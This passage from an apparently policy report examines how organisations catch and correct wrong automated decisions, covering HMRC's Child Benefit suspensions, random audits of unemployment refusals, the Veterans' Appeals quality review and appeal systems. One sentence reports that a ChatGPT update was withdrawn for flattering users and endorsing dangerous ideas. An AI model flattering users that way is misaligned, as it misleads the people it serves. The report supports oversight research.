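The figures in the news that winter were much less accurate. In January 2026 Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants as eligible and just under 5% as ineligible, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the ineligible share at 4.3%. It eventually reached 39%. HMRC had closed the easy cases first, and most of those still open involved people who had not replied. Marks did warn that the final share would probably be between 30% and 50%.

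HMRC had also miscounted. In March, after further checks, it corrected the number confirmed as eligible by December from 17,048 to 12,800, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The press had been right that thousands of suspensions were wrong, but anyone who stopped following the story in January would have thought that nearly all of them were.

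As of April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Roughly one in 280 of the claimants HMRC had cleared received compensation. HMRC expects to pay little more because it has no outstanding complaints, and it cites the low number of complaints as a sign of how claimants fared. But complaints had stayed flat even while HMRC was stopping thousands of eligible families' payments, so they are a poor measure of the harm. Like the Robodebt settlement, the compensation depended on people coming forward.

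### The redesigned rollout

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now checks payroll records first and uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data as well as flights. Everyone now gets the same first form of 15 questions, whereas people who had travelled to Europe used to get 73 questions. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and can send it online. HMRC no longer stops payments when it opens an enquiry. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and then another month before it decides whether to end the claim.

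The month's notice probably protects more people than the payroll check that got so much attention. In the pilot, the check identified only 527 of the 1,938 eligible people (27%), because it cannot clear someone who is self-employed or has no job. The simpler version that HMRC ran in the autumn accounted for 38% of the eligible people in the first rollout. Some of the rest had probably proved their case before HMRC ran the check, but many would have lost their payments even if it had stayed in place.

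By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, but the rest were eligible, so the program still flags many families who should keep their benefit. Most of them now have to fill in a form but no longer lose the money first.

HMRC expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million it once forecast. It proposes to make up some of the shortfall by searching a longer period of travel records, one of the changes that went wrong in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences from before the benefit began.

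### An experiment with public and private complaints

The timing problem in the HMRC case disappears if researchers decide at random which complaints become public. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, did this with complaints about pollution in China. The government requires 24,620 large industrial plants to have monitors that report emissions every hour. Regulators and the public can see the readings, yet a third of the plants exceeded emissions limits at some point in 2019.

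The researchers assigned one-seventh of the plants to a control group, five-sevenths to private complaints and one-seventh to public ones. From May to December 2020, whenever a plant in either complaint group broke a limit, a volunteer could file a complaint, up to about once a week per plant. Volunteers complained privately to the regulator by phone, official website or direct message, or to the company by phone. For public complaints, they posted much the same text on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. They filed 2,941 complaints.

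On an average day, about 94 in every 10,000 plants in the control group broke a limit. Private complaints reduced this by 24%, to about 71, and public complaints reduced it by 62%, to about 36. Average concentrations of sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, fell by 12% at plants in the public-complaint group.

The researchers also paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to these posts and 65% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant. They could already see the pollution in their own data, so the added likes and shares only made more people seem to care about it. Buntaine and colleagues learned from interviews that local officials were under pressure to protect economic growth but also feared that public anger could end their careers.

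HMRC similarly had the payroll records from the start. The experiment makes it more plausible that publicity changed how urgently officials used information they already held. But the size of the effect may not carry over. A Chinese regulator that answers a complaint is acting against somebody else's factory, while an agency that corrects a wrong decision has to admit its own fault. The monitors left little doubt that a plant had broken the limit, but an agency can dispute whether a claimant was entitled to money. Most of the plants also already owned the equipment they needed and only had to keep it running. Restoring a payment may be as easy, but rewriting a program is harder. British officials are unlikely to fear unrest as Chinese officials do, though they may fear a parliamentary hearing.

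The study is also a reminder that private complaints can work. They cut violations by almost a quarter without anyone outside seeing them.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity about one organisation may also make others check their own conduct. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. This created something close to an experiment. A builder fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 probably run similarly dangerous sites, but where the cutoff is $40,000, only the second gets a press release. If safety then improves more at workplaces near the second builder, the press release is the likely cause.

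After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of Johnson's study. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

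The improvement appeared only where trade unions were strong. The study suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly response from their workers, who could use the bad publicity in negotiations. People on benefits and banned users seldom have an organisation like a union. In the Child Benefit case, MPs and the Treasury Committee applied some of that pressure. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called HMRC "cavalier" with people's finances (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

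The American result suggests that the damage to HMRC's reputation could make other agencies more careful. HMRC has shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions, which is considering using the same travel data, but it is too early to tell whether the department will make fewer mistakes. The comparison is also limited because nearby employers knew which safety rules they might be breaking, while an agency may not know that its program is faulty. Fear of bad publicity therefore helps only if it also prompts the agency to check for faults.

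Unlike a newspaper campaign, OSHA's press releases also covered any fine above the cutoff, whether or not the victims were sympathetic or knew a journalist. By this report's definition, that makes them closer to a built-in stage than to outside pressure.

### Post Office Horizon

Publicity took far longer to work against Horizon, the accounting system that the state-owned Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most branches and had to cover any missing money themselves. Faults in Horizon made it report shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people for theft or false accounting. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having the problem.

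In May 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. Later that year Alan Bates, who had lost a branch in Wales, helped found a campaign group. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office appointed independent investigators in 2012, but it continued to defend its Horizon system after they reported problems. 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing the case.

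More than 900 people had convictions linked to Horizon, but even after the ruling, the courts had overturned only about 100 by the start of 2024. Many of the others had not appealed, and some wanted nothing more to do with the courts. In the first week of January, ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama that millions watched. On 10 January the prime minister promised a new law. In May, Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, without requiring anyone to apply.

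Ministers already knew most of the facts in the drama. The High Court had ruled four years earlier, a public inquiry was hearing evidence, and an official advisory board had urged the government to overturn the convictions in bulk. As with the Chinese regulators, the main change was that more people cared, and 2024 was an election year. The government might have passed such a law anyway, but it is hard to believe it would have announced one that week.

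The case also shows how much work may precede successful publicity. The scriptwriters could draw on 15 years of reporting, campaigning and litigation. Earlier coverage had helped subpostmasters find one another, but it had not made the Post Office give way.

### Who gets the publicity

The "fire alarm" defence of oversight by complaint depends on the people harmed being able to raise the alarm. To do so through a newspaper, they need a journalist to believe their story and think readers will care. The Child Benefit coverage featured a mother who missed her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and a woman who never travelled because she was in intensive care with sepsis. These were good cases to choose because they were easy to understand and HMRC could hardly defend its decisions. A parent who had spent ten weeks abroad with a sick relative and worked irregularly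 for cash might have been just as eligible, but would have made a more complicated story.

Access to journalists and politicians also helps. Some people recovered their Meta accounts within a day of a call from the BBC. In the Netherlands, parents had to wait until two persistent MPs and reporters with leaked documents took up their case. People who speak little English or have no settled address are less likely to find a journalist or an MP, but may be at least as likely to receive a wrong decision.

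Faults that cost each person a lot also tend to get more publicity than faults that cost more in total but little per person. Suppose one faulty program stops £1,400 a year in Child Benefit for 200 families, and another underpays 200,000 people by £10 each. The first fault costs claimants £280,000 and the second £2 million. A reporter can easily find a distressed parent affected by the first, but people affected by the second may never notice.

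People who go public have to give up some privacy. Maria would not let The Detail use her real name, and Willis had to talk about a family funeral. The risk can be greater when an agency fights back, as Australia's did when it used information about benefit recipients in its media strategy for Robodebt.

It is less clear that publicity for some people harms others. If a team can review ten cases a day, and managers send it 50 cases from the newspapers, everyone else waits an extra week. But the Chinese experiment tested for a similar effect by making complaints more common in some cities than in others. Plants that received no complaints did not pollute more in cities with more complaints. In Britain, HMRC checked payroll records for every open case, so the coverage also helped people who had never spoken to a reporter. Favouritism matters most when an organisation responds only by correcting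 individual cases.

### Repairing only what was in the news

Officials under pressure are likely to start with the fault in the headlines. HMRC's early response was a promise to people in Northern Ireland who had left the United Kingdom through the Republic of Ireland. It would not suspend their payments without first asking where they lived. Although Maria's was the first case in the first story, the promise did not cover her, because she had flown out of Belfast and come back through Dublin. HMRC did not answer The Detail's questions about people who had made the same kind of journey.

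The next change also matched the coverage closely. Maria, Pilbrow and others had said their payroll records would clear them, and HMRC brought back the payroll check. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* pointed out that this would not help people who were self-employed or on benefits. HMRC soon went further and gave everyone a month's notice, but the order of the changes suggests it was responding to the cases it had heard about.

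Officials may also apologise without changing their view of the system. According to an internal report obtained by The Detail, HMRC told the Cabinet Office in mid-November 2025 that the data sharing was working "as expected" and that it still expected to find about 64% of claimants ineligible. Although HMRC had by then publicly abandoned suspending payments first, the report defended the practice, partly on the grounds that it prompted people to get in touch.

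Harm that never became news may get no remedy. HMRC directed its new measures at the 23,794 people in the first rollout. That group did not include the 1,411 eligible families in the pilot who had also lost their payments without warning. Similarly, the Horizon law did not cover people convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s.

Some of HMRC's changes went well beyond the cases reported in the press. It commissioned an internal audit, which reported in December 2025 that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme. It then set up a group of directors to oversee Child Benefit checks, and it plans formal risk assessments whenever it uses Home Office data. But the National Audit Office found that HMRC could not calculate how long eligible families had waited for their money, and recommended that it track claimants' experience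 as well as fraud. The National Audit Office did not examine individual claims, so neither its report nor the press coverage could establish how many of the people HMRC counted as ineligible had been living in Britain all along and had never replied.

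## Finding errors that nobody has appealed

Without waiting for complaints, HMRC could estimate how many of the families who never replied were living in Britain by picking some of their closed cases at random and checking where each family lived.

One person's complaint is often too small to justify a search for the cause. Suppose that tracing the fault in the matching program would cost £50,000 and Marian's claim is worth £5,000. An agency that looked only at her case could reasonably decide not to search. But if the program has misidentified 1,000 people, the search could recover £5 million. In *Technological Due Process*, the American law professor Danielle Citron similarly argued that the usual legal test for how much procedure a person is owed does a poor job of weighing the fixed cost of deciphering software against the benefit of correcting many decisions. She proposed partly replacing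 the contest between two sides with quality control by investigators.

### A random audit of refusals

American states have to audit their refusals of unemployment benefit. Every week they investigate random samples of recent refusals, whether or not the worker appealed. They sample three kinds of refusal separately and investigate at least 150 of each a year. According to the US Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, investigators review the agency's records and contact the worker, former employers and anyone else with relevant facts, such as a doctor. The samples can include refusals for which the agency never sent a notice.

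These are the national results for the year to June 2023:

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Cases checked | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| How the last job ended | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Continuing conditions, such as looking for work | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.9% | 10.8% |

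The percentages work out to about 743,000 wrong refusals. When the investigators finished, about 624,000 of them (84%) had not been corrected by either the agency or an appeal. States are supposed to complete most investigations within 90 days, so later appeals may have corrected more. Even so, this estimate is much better evidence of uncorrected errors than an overturn rate.

Investigators check only the reason the agency gave, so some of these workers may have been ineligible for another reason. The audit covers decisions by both staff and software, so it can't show how often automation caused the errors.

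The audit also records the causes of errors. O'Rourke (2025) analysed these in *Workers Denied* for the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group. In 45% of the wrong refusals over past work or pay, the agency had followed its procedures, which could not have detected the error. In half of the wrong refusals over how a job ended, the agency had identified the issue but taken the wrong action. More careful staff might prevent the second kind of error, but preventing the first requires better information or a different procedure.

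### How many cases to check

The simplest audit asks whether there are any errors at all. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 5% of decisions are wrong, an auditor needs to check 59 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The number rises to 299 if 1% are wrong, and to 2,995 if one in 1,000 is wrong. An agency that checks 299 cases and finds no errors can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%. But if the agency makes a million decisions, a rate just below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 wrong ones.

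Estimating the error rate usually takes a larger sample. If an auditor checks 400 cases and finds that 10% are wrong, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029

The true error rate is probably between about 7% and 13%. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many cases. The number of decisions the agency makes hardly matters, since a sample of 400 cases gives almost the same margin for 50,000 decisions as for five million.

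An auditor may be able to stop before checking the whole sample. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested audits that check cases one at a time in random order until the evidence crosses a boundary set in advance. If 20 of the first 40 suspensions are wrong, there is little reason to check another 360 before pausing the program. The boundary has to be stricter than in an ordinary test, because an auditor who looks at the results after every case has many chances to be misled by an unlucky run.

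### Small groups and rare but grave errors

A random sample of decisions often misses errors that affect few people, even when the harm is severe. Suppose that 100 of an agency's 100,000 decisions wrongly leave someone with no income. A random sample of 400 decisions has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 100.

Small groups raise a similar problem. In California, only eight of the 128 refusals checked under continuing conditions were about reporting rules, such as filing a claim late. The audit put their error rate at 38%. If three of the eight were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 75%.

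Auditors can check extra cases from a small group and then weight each group's error rate by its share of all decisions. Suppose an agency makes 95,000 decisions about people with one address and 5,000 about people with none. Auditors check 200 from each group and find error rates of 5% and 20%. The weighted overall rate is 5.75%. A simple average would give 12.5%, more than double the correct figure.

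The agency might check all or a large share of the most serious decisions, such as those that stop a household's whole income. This is more likely to catch the errors that do the most harm, but the agency can't estimate its overall error rate from these cases alone.

A random audit can also show which kinds of cases to check next. Of the refusals American workers received over past work or pay, 7% came after the state had recalculated the worker's entitlement without trying an alternative period of earnings, but these cases made up about 36% of the wrong refusals. O'Rourke suggests that recalculated cases may be harder because their wage records are more often incomplete.

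### Hiding the system's answer

A checker who knows what the system decided may agree with it, as many radiologists did when they saw a wrong rating. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a stricter check of a dataset for testing AI models on decisions governed by rules. Three reviewers independently examined each of 400 items sampled at random from 6,913. They could see the rule and the evidence but not the AI models' judgements or one another's answers. They discussed disagreements only afterwards and recorded how they resolved them.

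In Marian's case, the checker would see the bank data and her application, but not the program's conclusion that the account was hers. The sample would also have to include some approved claims, because if it contained only refusals, the checker would always know the system's answer. Including approvals would also let the audit count wrong payments as well as wrong refusals.

The American unemployment audit is less strict. Its investigators begin with the agency's own file, though they also look for new facts.

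### What counts as the right answer

A checker needs evidence from outside the file, because the file itself may be wrong. For Marian, that might be the address or signature the bank holds for the account. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that a more intensive review of some cases can produce a set of roughly "right" decisions to compare with the system's.

The checker also needs the right rule. In the unemployment audit, investigators judge refusals against the law, administrative rules and "official policy", according to the Department of Labor (2024). If a state's policy misstates the law, investigators who follow the policy may pass every refusal based on it, much as Australian testers passed software that matched outdated business rules. Somebody therefore has to compare the policy with the law separately.

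Some decisions have no single right answer. Two careful officials may disagree about whether an excuse for missing an appointment was reasonable. An audit should report those cases separately, or ordinary differences of judgement will look like errors.

Auditors' choice of what to test matters as much as how they draw the sample. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large platforms, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists the methods used. KPMG took random samples at TikTok, and FTI Consulting did the same at X. At Facebook and Instagram, EY used "attribute sampling", which means checking whether each item has a particular property. If the property is "the user received a reason", a platform could pass while banning thousands of people by mistake. Testing whether the user had broken the rule would be more useful, but it would take longer.

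### The failed quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from American veterans who have been refused disability payments or other benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court reversed or sent back.

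Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, examined nearly 600,000 cases. Draft decisions were selected at random for an extra check, so the checked and unchecked drafts should have been alike in other respects. If the check worked, veterans should have appealed against the checked decisions less often, or the court should have found fault with fewer of them. Neither happened to any appreciable degree, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have shown up.

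The researchers concluded that the check was probably ineffective by design. Every error the lawyers recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, which was usually between 91% and 95%. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published online by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, report that the lawyers found inadequate reasoning only a sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as free of error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them. The three-quarters figure covers only people who appealed, so the comparison of the same decisions is stronger evidence.

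An example shows why such a lenient check could achieve so little. Suppose the court would send back 75 of every 100 decisions that veterans appeal, and the lawyers flag six of those 100. Even if the judges correct all six, the court will still send back at least 69.

David Ames, another of the researchers, had run the Board's review office. He said in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

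The problems continued after the study. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that reviewers still counted only errors they considered "undebatable". Most of the team and its chief had to agree that there was an error before they could tell the judge, who was free to ignore them. The Board did not track whether judges made the corrections. In 2022 it found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from its newer appeals system and reported 91.9% accuracy. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back more than 80% of the cases it received, in full or in part. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years the GAO examined.

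The court's figures show that the Board's accuracy rate measured something very different from what the court looked for, but they do not show that 80% of these veterans should have won. The court's most common complaint was that the Board had not explained its decision properly, a standard the Board considered subjective, and a badly explained decision can still be right. Many cases went back by agreement, without a judge examining them, and the court rarely reversed the Board outright. In a later update, the GAO said the Board was developing monthly reports to show its judges which of their decisions the court had returned.

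This study is strong evidence against one kind of quality check, but not against random audits in general. The unemployment audit also uses random samples and government staff, but its investigators look for new facts and don't limit themselves to "undebatable" errors. They find that about one refusal in eight is wrong.

### Grouping calls, complaints and overturned decisions

A random audit may take months, while people affected by a new fault often call within days. To use those calls, an agency has to record what each one is about. If three callers, two people who complain and one who wins an appeal all say the agency lost their documents, the agency has six reports of the same fault. If separate teams handle calls, complaints and appeals, and none records the cause, the agency may not notice the pattern.

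The agency also needs a threshold for starting an investigation, or staff can always decide to wait another week. Suppose an office averages four calls a week about lost documents. If the calls are independent, it will get ten or more in a week less than 1% of the time, so ten could trigger an investigation. But if the office tracks 50 causes, each averaging four calls a week, it will have a false alarm about every two and a half weeks. Raising the threshold to 13 would reduce that to about one every 17 months, though the office would then be slower to notice a real fault.

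The number of decisions matters too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing harm with how much a system is used, since total harm can grow even as each use becomes safer. If an agency doubles its suspensions and calls rise by half, there are fewer calls per suspension. In 2025, however, calls to HMRC grew faster than open enquiries, which was a warning sign.

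Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for faults that affect some groups more than others. It compares a group's share of complaints with its share of the system's users. If people who share a name and birth date with someone else make up 2% of claimants but file 8% of complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of four. The test updates after each complaint and raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the factor exceeds a chosen level, such as two. It also adjusts for the number of groups, which limits false alarms.

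The researchers tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. Depending on the settings, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between late February and late April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. But the researchers already knew which condition to look for, and a vaccine regulator at the time would have had to work that out first.

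The result depends on who reports. If a group is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, and is overrepresented among reports by a factor of at least 1.75, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But a group that suffers twice as much harm and reports it half as often will look normal. Small groups also take longer to flag. If a fault affects everyone equally, no group will stand out, so the agency still has to watch the total number of reports.

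AI companies already get informal warnings of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after about a week because users were posting examples of the chatbot flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that social media worked here because the fault was widespread and made for entertaining posts. They propose a permanent system for collecting reports, with rules for what the organisation running it will do when a pattern appears. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

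### Learning from appeals

When reviewers overturn a decision, they often explain the mistake in writing. *ImmigrationReason* (2026) collects about 9,000 criticisms of US immigration officers' decisions made by the immigration service's appeals office. It suggests grouping them by type of error, then training a model to look for the same errors in other refusals, including any written by AI. This could help find errors in the cases of people who never appealed, but so far it is only a proposal. A model trained this way might also miss mistakes that seldom lead to an appeal.

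*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an e-commerce company. Reviewers had overturned 19 of the original decisions, and they recorded an average of 4.9 investigative steps in those cases, compared with 2.0 in the others. Perhaps the first decision-makers had investigated too little. But reviewers may also do more work, or write more of it down, when they are about to contradict a colleague. Twenty-seven cases are too few to show which explanation is right. A company could test this by investigating some randomly chosen new cases more deeply before the first decision.

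Combined figures can hide errors that a breakdown by type of decision would reveal. American health insurers publish their refusal and overturn rates for all services combined, according to *Public prior authorization data short on insight* in Becker's Hospital Review. An insurer could wrongly refuse nearly every request for one kind of scan without much effect on its overall rates.

### Comparing records before acting

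It is better to find a mistake before the money stops. Before suspending Marian's payments, the department could compare the address on the bank account with hers. If they differed, staff could ask her about the account while she was still being paid. HMRC's payroll check had a similar purpose until staff moved it to the end of the process.

O'Rourke reports that American unemployment agencies had found and dealt with under 1% of wrong refusals by matching their records against others, such as the national directory of new hires. These are the only figures here on how often such checks help people who were wrongly refused. They do not prove that matching is useless for this purpose, because agencies may use it mainly to find people they have overpaid.

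A second record also helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. In Georgia, wrong wage figures accounted for 98% of the errors in refusals over past work or pay. A separate audit of approved claims found that the state's wage records were correct only half the time. If an employer has wrongly treated a worker as a contractor, her wages won't appear in the state's records, so another database built from those records can't help her, though her payslips might.

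Some new tools would check decisions at this stage. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes one for software that screens job applicants. It estimates whether an applicant would have gone through if factors linked to a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, had not lowered the score. Employers can run it on a whole period's decisions, which can reveal a pattern but is too late to stop the rejections. They can also run it on each decision as it happens, so that a person reviews any flagged rejection before it becomes final. The tool looks only for discrimination, so it would not detect other errors, such as the software mixing up two applicants' CVs.

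### What an audit costs

If each check takes four hours, 400 cases take 1,600 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Having two people check each case independently would double that. The American unemployment audit investigated about 22,900 refusals in a year, fewer than four in every 1,000.

Cheaper checks can miss more. In a 1991 pilot on approved unemployment claims, the Department of Labor found that telephone investigations cost about half as much as in-person ones but detected only 60% as much overpayment in three of the four states. Investigators now do almost none of this work in person. In the 2023 figures, they got no interview or questionnaire from the worker for between 43% and 57% of refusals, depending on the type. The department says that records and other people usually supply enough information, but in a disputed resignation the investigator may be left with only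 the employer's account.

### Who should hold the results

The Board of Veterans' Appeals chose its own definition of an error, counted the errors and reported the result to its overseers. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by the same researchers, concludes that neither courts nor internal management can fix such a system alone. It calls for a mix of outside intervention, oversight by those affected and internal management.

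In the unemployment audit, state staff investigate the cases, but the federal government supplies the sampling software and random numbers, copies the results to its own database, calculates the error rates and publishes them with margins of error. If a state skips weeks or doesn't follow the method, the Department of Labor's reports include a warning beside that state's figures. State investigators might still be lenient with their own agency, but they would find it harder to change the definition of an error or withhold a bad result.

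Publication has not been enough to reduce the errors. Over the ten years that O'Rourke examined, between 9% and 19% of refusals were wrong. States correct the cases they sample when the law allows, but Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the people wrongly refused, probably because the decisions had become final. Correcting all of the roughly 2,700 wrong refusals in the national sample would not have helped about 740,000 other people unless states also found and removed the causes.

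Lawyers might be able to use such figures more if courts treated accuracy as part of a person's rights. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, should cover how courts ensure accurate decisions across many cases, as well as each person's chance to argue a case. They are writing about civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. If judges applied this idea to agencies, a published error rate could become evidence in a claim on behalf of everyone affected, including people who never appealed.

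## What a correction channel for AI decisions needs

A correction channel has to correct wrong decisions, including those affecting people who don't complain. It also has to let someone overrule the organisation and apply each correction to everyone with the same problem. A random audit can show how many decisions are wrong, but it doesn't correct them.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
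| Notice with reasons and the data used | Marian cannot tell that the savings belong to someone else |
| No penalty before a reply, except for stated urgent risks | HMRC stopped Child Benefit first and asked questions later |
| A reviewer with fresh evidence and binding powers | EU dispute bodies rarely see why a platform banned someone, and platforms can ignore them |
| A deadline with an automatic consequence | Toeslagen answered parents' objections many months late |
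| Automatic referral of refused appeals | People give up between one stage and the next |
| A duty to find everyone affected | Australia accepted hundreds of Robodebt rulings for the winners only |
| Authority to pause the system | DEWR went on cancelling payments for almost ten months after a legal warning |
| Published results | The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported an accuracy rate that hid most of its errors |
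| Stored inputs and model versions | Nobody can recreate an AI decision after the system has changed |
| A reviewer that does not share the model's errors | A second check repeats the first mistake |

### Notice and time to reply

A useful notice gives the rule, the facts the agency relied on and the source of those facts. Marian's notice would name the bank and give the last four digits of the account, so she could see at once that the account was not hers.

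Showing people the evidence can also lead them to drop weak appeals. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal is an independent body that hears appeals against traffic penalties in Wales and in England outside London. According to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), some motorists withdraw their appeals after looking more closely at the council's camera footage.

Payments should continue until the person has had time to reply, as they now do in HMRC's second rollout. Some cases cannot wait, such as an account that is sending threats. The organisation should list these exceptions in advance, because staff could otherwise call every case urgent. A person should check each urgent suspension within, say, three days.

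Continued payment does not help someone who is asking for something new, so reviews of these requests have to be fast. Patients who appealed after Medicare Advantage insurers refused them a place in a skilled nursing facility waited an average of six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*. Many had to stay in hospital while they waited. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing facilities, which lose business when insurers refuse, but it took the figures from a federal inspector general.

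### A reviewer with evidence and binding powers

Traffic appeals show what a simple, binding review can do. Councils issue many of the penalties from camera images and number-plate recognition. In the year to March 2026, the tribunal closed 21,514 appeals and motorists won 7,152 of them. The council or charging authority did not contest 4,831 of the appeals that motorists won, about two-thirds. One reason is that motorists often do not produce a bank statement, medical evidence or proof that they had sold the car until they appeal, and the authority sees it before an adjudicator does. Motorists won about one in five of the appeals that authorities contested.

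Authorities may also drop a case because defending a small penalty costs more than the penalty is worth. This helps the motorist who appealed, but if the problem was a misleading road sign, everyone else who drove past it and paid doesn't get their money back.

The traffic tribunal closes about 72% of cases within 28 days, while the British benefits tribunal takes an average of 37 weeks. Nearly 95% of the traffic tribunal's appellants do everything online. Its headline figure for cases closed within a week is 25%, but its own chart shows 19%. Most traffic cases need less evidence than a disability claim, so a benefits tribunal could not simply copy the timetable. The traffic adjudicators also have no power to consider mitigating circumstances, so they cannot help someone whose penalty is lawful but harsh.

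Even a fast online tribunal hears from few of the people it could help. Southend-on-Sea City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* shows that the council rejected 929 formal challenges in 2024–25 and motorists took only 54 cases to the tribunal. The council did not contest 17 of those cases and lost another seven.

### Deadlines that change something

A missed deadline should have an automatic effect. Under England's parking regulations, a council that does not answer a formal challenge within 56 days must treat it as accepted and cancel the penalty. By contrast, a user who wins a default decision under the EU's Digital Services Act can still be left without their account.

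If an agency misses the deadline for deciding an appeal over a benefit, its software could resume payments the next day and continue them until there is a decision. The agency, rather than the claimant, would then lose money from the delay. The reinstatement should be provisional, or an ineligible person could keep a benefit indefinitely because a file went missing.

Automatic approval would be riskier in medicine, where the wrong treatment can hurt the patient. If a Medicare Advantage insurer misses its deadline for deciding an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything, according to the *MA appeal chart*.

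### Automatic referral in Medicare Advantage

The insurer must also send the file to the independent reviewer if it decides the appeal on time but upholds any part of its refusal. The reviewer is a company under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* gives the reviewer 72 hours for urgent requests, 30 days for most other requests for treatment and 60 days for payment disputes. If the reviewer sides with the patient, the insurer must cover the service. The right to this review was already in the 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, so the arrangement has long been in use.

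Most patients do not seek outside review when they have to request it themselves. Indiana's *Grievance and Appeal Statistics* show that health insurers in the state upheld 916 refusals on internal appeal in 2025, while patients filed 163 external appeals. The totals include some pending cases, but roughly four in five people who lost an internal appeal seem not to have filed an external one.

Automatic referral removes that loss, but reviewers overturn few of the denials referred to them. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* reports that the Medicare reviewer received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and overturned 3%, down from 7.1% in 2016. In Indiana, outside reviewers overturned 43% of the refusals they saw. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* puts the rate at 46%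 in four other states between 2019 and 2023.

People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, which explains only part of the gap. Indiana's reviewers overturned about eight refusals for every 100 that insurers had upheld, while Medicare's reviewer examined every upheld refusal and overturned only three in 100.

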